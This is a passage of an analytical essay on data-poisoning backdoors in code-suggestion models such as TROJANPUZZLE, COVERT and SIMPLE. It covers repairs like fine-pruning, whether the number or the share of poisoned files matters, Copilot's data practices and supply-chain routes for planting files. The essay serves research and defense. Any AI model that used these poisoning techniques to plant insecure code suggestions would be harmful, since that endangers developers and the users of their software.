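Aghakhani and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the poisoned model on the same 10,000 clean files without removing any neurons, a control that would show whether pruning helped. Two of their other results suggest that it did little. Removing 8% of the neurons weakened the attacks more at first than removing 4%, but after ten epochs the results were similar. And ten poisoned files among 10,000 kept the attacks at full strength for three epochs, though so few files can hardly have changed which neurons were least active. Either pruning had not removed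 the behavior, or the ten files quickly restored it.

Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-pruning. They removed 80% of the units in the last layer of GPT-2, a much larger share, and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The rate at which the poisoned model gave the weak encryption mode as its first suggestion fell from 100% to 0%, and the rate for the outdated protocol fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. The repair worked less well on Pythia, where one attack still produced the insecure option as the first suggestion a third of the time. Accuracy in predicting code also fell more than in the later study, by up to about 2.5 points for GPT-2 and 7 points for Pythia, which Schuster and colleagues consider a serious loss for a coding assistant.

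Some of the contrast comes from how the two groups measured success. In the encryption case, the weak mode was still among GPT-2's top five suggestions 93.6% of the time after the repair. Attack@10 also counts suggestions beyond the first, so the repair would have looked much weaker by a similar measure. The repair worked better against the outdated protocol, which dropped out of the top five in 38.5% of cases.

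*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) describes a test of lighter repairs on a CodeGen model with about 6 billion parameters, poisoned with TROJANPUZZLE. One was prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before every prompt and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. It removed the cross-site scripting and deserialization flaws, but path traversal and SQL injection remained. Path traversal was also hard to remove from unpoisoned models, perhaps because whether a file path is safe depends on the rest of the program. Path traversal is the only weakness on which Aghakhani and colleagues tried fine-pruning, so their results may understate how well a repair would work on the others.

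## What the findings mean for training on public code

Filters can miss the hidden files, and the repairs tried so far often leave much of the poison's effect in place. How much this matters in practice depends on whether an attacker could get such files into a real coding assistant, and the resulting code into finished software. The argument that they could has four premises:

- Anyone can publish code in the places where developers of models collect it.
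- These developers collect it with little vetting.
- A few poisoned files are enough to change what a model suggests.
- Programmers accept suggestions with little checking.

This is a supply-chain argument because the flaw reaches the victim through a tool they rely on. The argument depends on all four premises, so a company could block the attack by making any one of them false. In their experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues test only whether a few files are enough. They assume the other three premises, with some support from earlier work.

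### Getting files into the training data

The least doubtful premise is that anyone can publish code, but a published file still has to be selected for training. Filtering by popularity is a weak barrier because attackers can buy GitHub stars. Attackers may not need to publish under a new name, either. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes how they can buy expired web domains that a dataset's index still points to and replace the original content with their own.

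There is less evidence on vetting. Aghakhani and colleagues write that developers often take in outside data without much human checking, and they cite a survey in which people working in industry ranked data poisoning as the top threat to machine learning. The survey shows that companies worry about poisoning, but not that they fail to check for it.

### What GitHub says about Copilot's data

The paper opens with GitHub Copilot, the best-known coding assistant, but the experiments poisoned CodeGen models and did not attack Copilot. This distinction is easily lost, as when the published review of the paper credits Schuster and colleagues with showing that models such as Copilot can be poisoned, though they tested GPT-2 and Pythia.

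Copilot Chat also uses a variety of models, according to GitHub's *Application card* for it, and customers can connect others from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. GitHub describes the training data as a large body of publicly available text and code, and warns that Copilot may repeat errors in it.

According to *The road to better completions*, published by GitHub in October 2025, GitHub's model that completes code as a developer types is trained on a "curated, de-duplicated" collection of public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, partly on synthetic examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards useful suggestions.

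Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has also trained models on data from people's interactions with Copilot, including their code, their comments and the suggestions they accept. The policy, announced in March, applies to users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, and excludes the Business and Enterprise plans.

Curation and de-duplication are evidence against the premise that the data gets little vetting, though GitHub does not explain what the curation involves. Neither announcement mentions screening for poisoned files, but GitHub may well screen for them without saying so, because a published filter is easier to evade. Attackers might also be able to poison the interaction data, since some of it comes from free accounts, but that would depend on how GitHub selects and uses it.

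The experiments more closely resemble fine-tuning at a smaller company that downloads an open model and trains it further on code from GitHub. Such a company may have fewer people to check the data, and its training set may be close in size to the ones Aghakhani and colleagues used. The supply-chain argument is therefore stronger for smaller companies than for Copilot.

### Whether the number of files matters or their share

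If an attack depends on the share of files that are poisoned, an attacker has to plant more of them as training sets grow, but a huge training set offers little protection if only the number matters.

To find out which matters more, Aghakhani and colleagues kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the size of the fine-tuning set. The table gives attack@10, averaged over the four weaknesses and three epochs.

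| Files in the fine-tuning set | Share poisoned | SIMPLE | COVERT | TROJANPUZZLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.2% | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 160,000 | 0.1% | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |

When the share of poisoned files was halved, TROJANPUZZLE succeeded about as often as before. SIMPLE and COVERT each lost about six percentage points, roughly a seventh of their earlier success rates. Success was therefore not proportional to the share of poisoned files.

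In the path traversal trial, the researchers also tripled the set from 80,000 to 240,000 files, which cut the poisoned share to 0.067%. The best rates over three epochs were 77.5% for SIMPLE, 80% for COVERT and 55% for TROJANPUZZLE. Only SIMPLE's rate differed from the smaller set, where it was 80%, a difference of one test prompt out of 40. But path traversal was an easy case for the attacker, because the model sometimes suggested the insecure call before any poisoning. The success rate of a rarer payload, like the one in the Flask case, might fall more with the extra clean data.

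Aghakhani and colleagues explain these results by memorization. Large language models can memorize rare items in their training data, such as one person's private details, so they can also learn from a few poisoned files. This explanation fits SIMPLE and COVERT well, but it fits TROJANPUZZLE less well, because no file contains the complete payload and the model has to learn a pattern of substitution. The extra clean data still weakened TROJANPUZZLE the least.

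The main weakness of the evidence is the narrow range of dataset sizes it covers. Aghakhani and colleagues drew their files from 18,310 repositories, and GitHub's collection for Copilot covers more than 500 times as many. A result that holds when the data triples may not hold at that scale.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere published a much larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of several sizes from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on all of them, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack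 was not reliable with 100 documents.

The two studies differ in ways that matter for code:

| | Code-suggestion experiments | October 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Fine-tuning | Mainly pre-training, with some fine-tuning |
| Model size (parameters) | 350 million when the clean data varied | 600 million to 13 billion in pre-training |
| Poison | 160 files | 250 documents |
| Increase in clean data | Up to 3 times | More than 20 times |
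| What sets off the behavior | Code that developers write anyway | A fixed phrase |
| Behavior taught in the main tests | A particular insecure call | Gibberish |

Learning to produce gibberish after a fixed phrase is probably much easier than learning to suggest a particular insecure call in the right kind of program. The fine-tuning tests were closer to the code experiments because they taught existing models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In those tests too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Anthropic cautioned when announcing the study that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more complex behavior, such as backdooring code.

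The 2025 study makes it more likely that the code result would hold with far more data, but it doesn't establish this. Souly and colleagues tested a wide range of dataset sizes but mostly taught models a simple behavior, while Aghakhani and colleagues taught a realistic one over a narrow range.

Even if a fixed number of poisoned files is enough, an attacker may have to plant more, because curation will discard some and de-duplication would remove most of the copies that Aghakhani and colleagues used for SIMPLE and COVERT. Later training could also weaken what the model learned, as it did when the path traversal trial ran to ten epochs. Carefully selecting which samples to poison might help the attacker. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* that such selection makes attacks more successful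 at very low poisoning rates, though they tested bug detection, clone detection and code repair rather than code suggestion.

### Whether programmers would catch the flaw

Aghakhani and colleagues rely on the user study by Perry and colleagues for their premise that programmers check little. That study supports the general worry that assistants lead to insecure code, but it did not involve planted payloads. Aghakhani and colleagues did not give their poisoned models to programmers either, so their success rates measure only how often a model suggests insecure code. Some developers would reject or rewrite the insecure line.

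GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate. It then also began to count how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, because developers delete some suggestions after accepting them. These deletions are only mildly reassuring, since developers are most likely to delete code that fails or doesn't fit, and the insecure Flask call works for an ordinary visitor.

GitHub tells users to review and test generated code, especially in security-sensitive applications, but that doesn't show that they do. Copilot Chat has an agent mode, in which the model plans a task, edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until the task is done. A developer who reviews a large batch of changes at the end may look less closely at each line than one who accepts a single suggestion. But an agent can also run a security scanner while it works.

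Careful programmers reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. Millions of developers use Copilot's completions, so a flaw that most of them catch could still end up in many programs. For the same reason, a low attack success rate would be less reassuring in a popular assistant than in a small company's internal tool.

### What the authors recommend

Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that companies that filter training data should examine comments and docstrings as well as working code. They also conclude that either researchers should develop training methods that resist poisoning, or companies should rigorously test code suggestions before showing them to programmers.

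The advice on comments follows most directly from the experiments, since COVERT succeeded with payloads that ordinary code scanners ignore. It also suits companies that want to keep comments and docstrings in their training data. GitHub, for example, deliberately trains its completion model on pairs of docstrings and functions. But checking comments for complete payloads would still miss TROJANPUZZLE.

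The call for resistant training methods is more of a research goal than a recommendation a company could follow, because the paper offers no such method.

Testing suggestions is more practical, and Yan and colleagues' objection to the hidden attacks also supports it, but the tests have to look for security flaws. GitHub describes checking whether its completion model's suggestions build and pass tests, and having a language model score them for quality, relevance and helpfulness. The Flask payload could do well on all of these. In GitHub (2023), the company's chief legal officer described another safeguard, a system that blocks insecure coding patterns in Copilot's suggestions. A filter like that could stop a known flaw whether it came from poisoning or from ordinary bad code.

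### The reviewers' two concerns

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024 and published the reviewers' assessment with it. The reviewers praised the attack for removing "a crucial limitation of prior work", which left vulnerable code visible in the training files. They also listed two concerns about TROJANPUZZLE.

The attack does not work in every case, because it depends on a suitable link between the trigger and the payload. The reviewers asked for an example involving improper input validation, a broad class of flaws in which a program fails to check the data it receives, but the authors could not provide one.

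In their reply, Aghakhani and colleagues accept that TROJANPUZZLE cannot work for every vulnerability, but say the example is missing because they had decided to test only on code from real repositories and could not find any with a suitable context. CodeQL's documentation has a textbook example, in which a faulty pattern fails to check properly where a web link leads, but using it would have broken their rule.

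The reply explains why the experiment is missing but does not answer the wider concern. The SQL trial had already shown how much the restriction can matter, since most of the relevant files had nothing suitable to copy. If suitable code is so rare that the researchers could not find it, an attacker would have few developers to target. The concern does not apply to COVERT.

The other concern was that TROJANPUZZLE's limited success rate makes it less practical, even though its files are harder to detect. Aghakhani and colleagues agree, but answer that they have demonstrated a new kind of attack and expect stronger ones to follow.

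Later work supports this prediction only in part. Yan and colleagues built an attack that is harder for scanners to detect, but they did it by disguising the payload rather than improving how TROJANPUZZLE fills in a missing word.

### Who has used the work

News coverage began within days of the release of the paper's first version in January 2023 and emphasized supply-chain attacks. Cyber Daily's *AI coding assistants trained to implant malicious code in Trojan Puzzle attack* (2023) warned that such attacks could follow if someone compromised a popular assistant. It also reported that assistants normally screen their training data with static analysis and signature filters. The research paper describes these as defenses a company might use and does not show that they are standard practice.

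Researchers working on defenses have made more substantial use of the attacks, as test cases. Gao and colleagues tested their tracing method against COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE, and the study of lighter repairs used a model poisoned with TROJANPUZZLE. Aghakhani and colleagues made such reuse easier by promising to release their code and poisoned data.

Surveys make less use of the TROJANPUZZLE paper. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, cite it in their introduction as an example of poisoning that makes a model generate malicious code. Their review also helps explain why claims about stealthy attacks can be hard to compare. Some researchers call an attack stealthy because its files are difficult to detect, others because it needs only a small share of the data. TROJANPUZZLE aims to make its files difficult to detect.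 In their summary of earlier attacks, Lee and colleagues describe TROJANPUZZLE as placing the payload outside executable code. That is equally true of COVERT, and the summary doesn't mention that TROJANPUZZLE also leaves a word out of the payload.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad published *AI Data Security*, which addresses the same risk more broadly. It advises organizations to track where their data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect tampering. Signatures would do little against the attacks described here, because they can show that nobody has changed a file since its author signed it, but in these attacks the author is the attacker. Records of origin are more useful, since a company that finds one poisoned file can then check everything else from the same source.

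Hershkovitz's 2026 primer for the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli research institute, draws on the review by Fendley and colleagues, the October 2025 study and a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It does not cite the TROJANPUZZLE paper. Hershkovitz recommends checking the origin and integrity of data early, combining several defenses, and planning for some poisoning to get through.

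None of the four prominent data poisoning cases in the primer involves a code model. Two were real incidents: users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce offensive messages in 2016, and a pro-Russian network has been spreading content that AI systems may absorb. The other two were research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on predicting doses of the drug warfarin.
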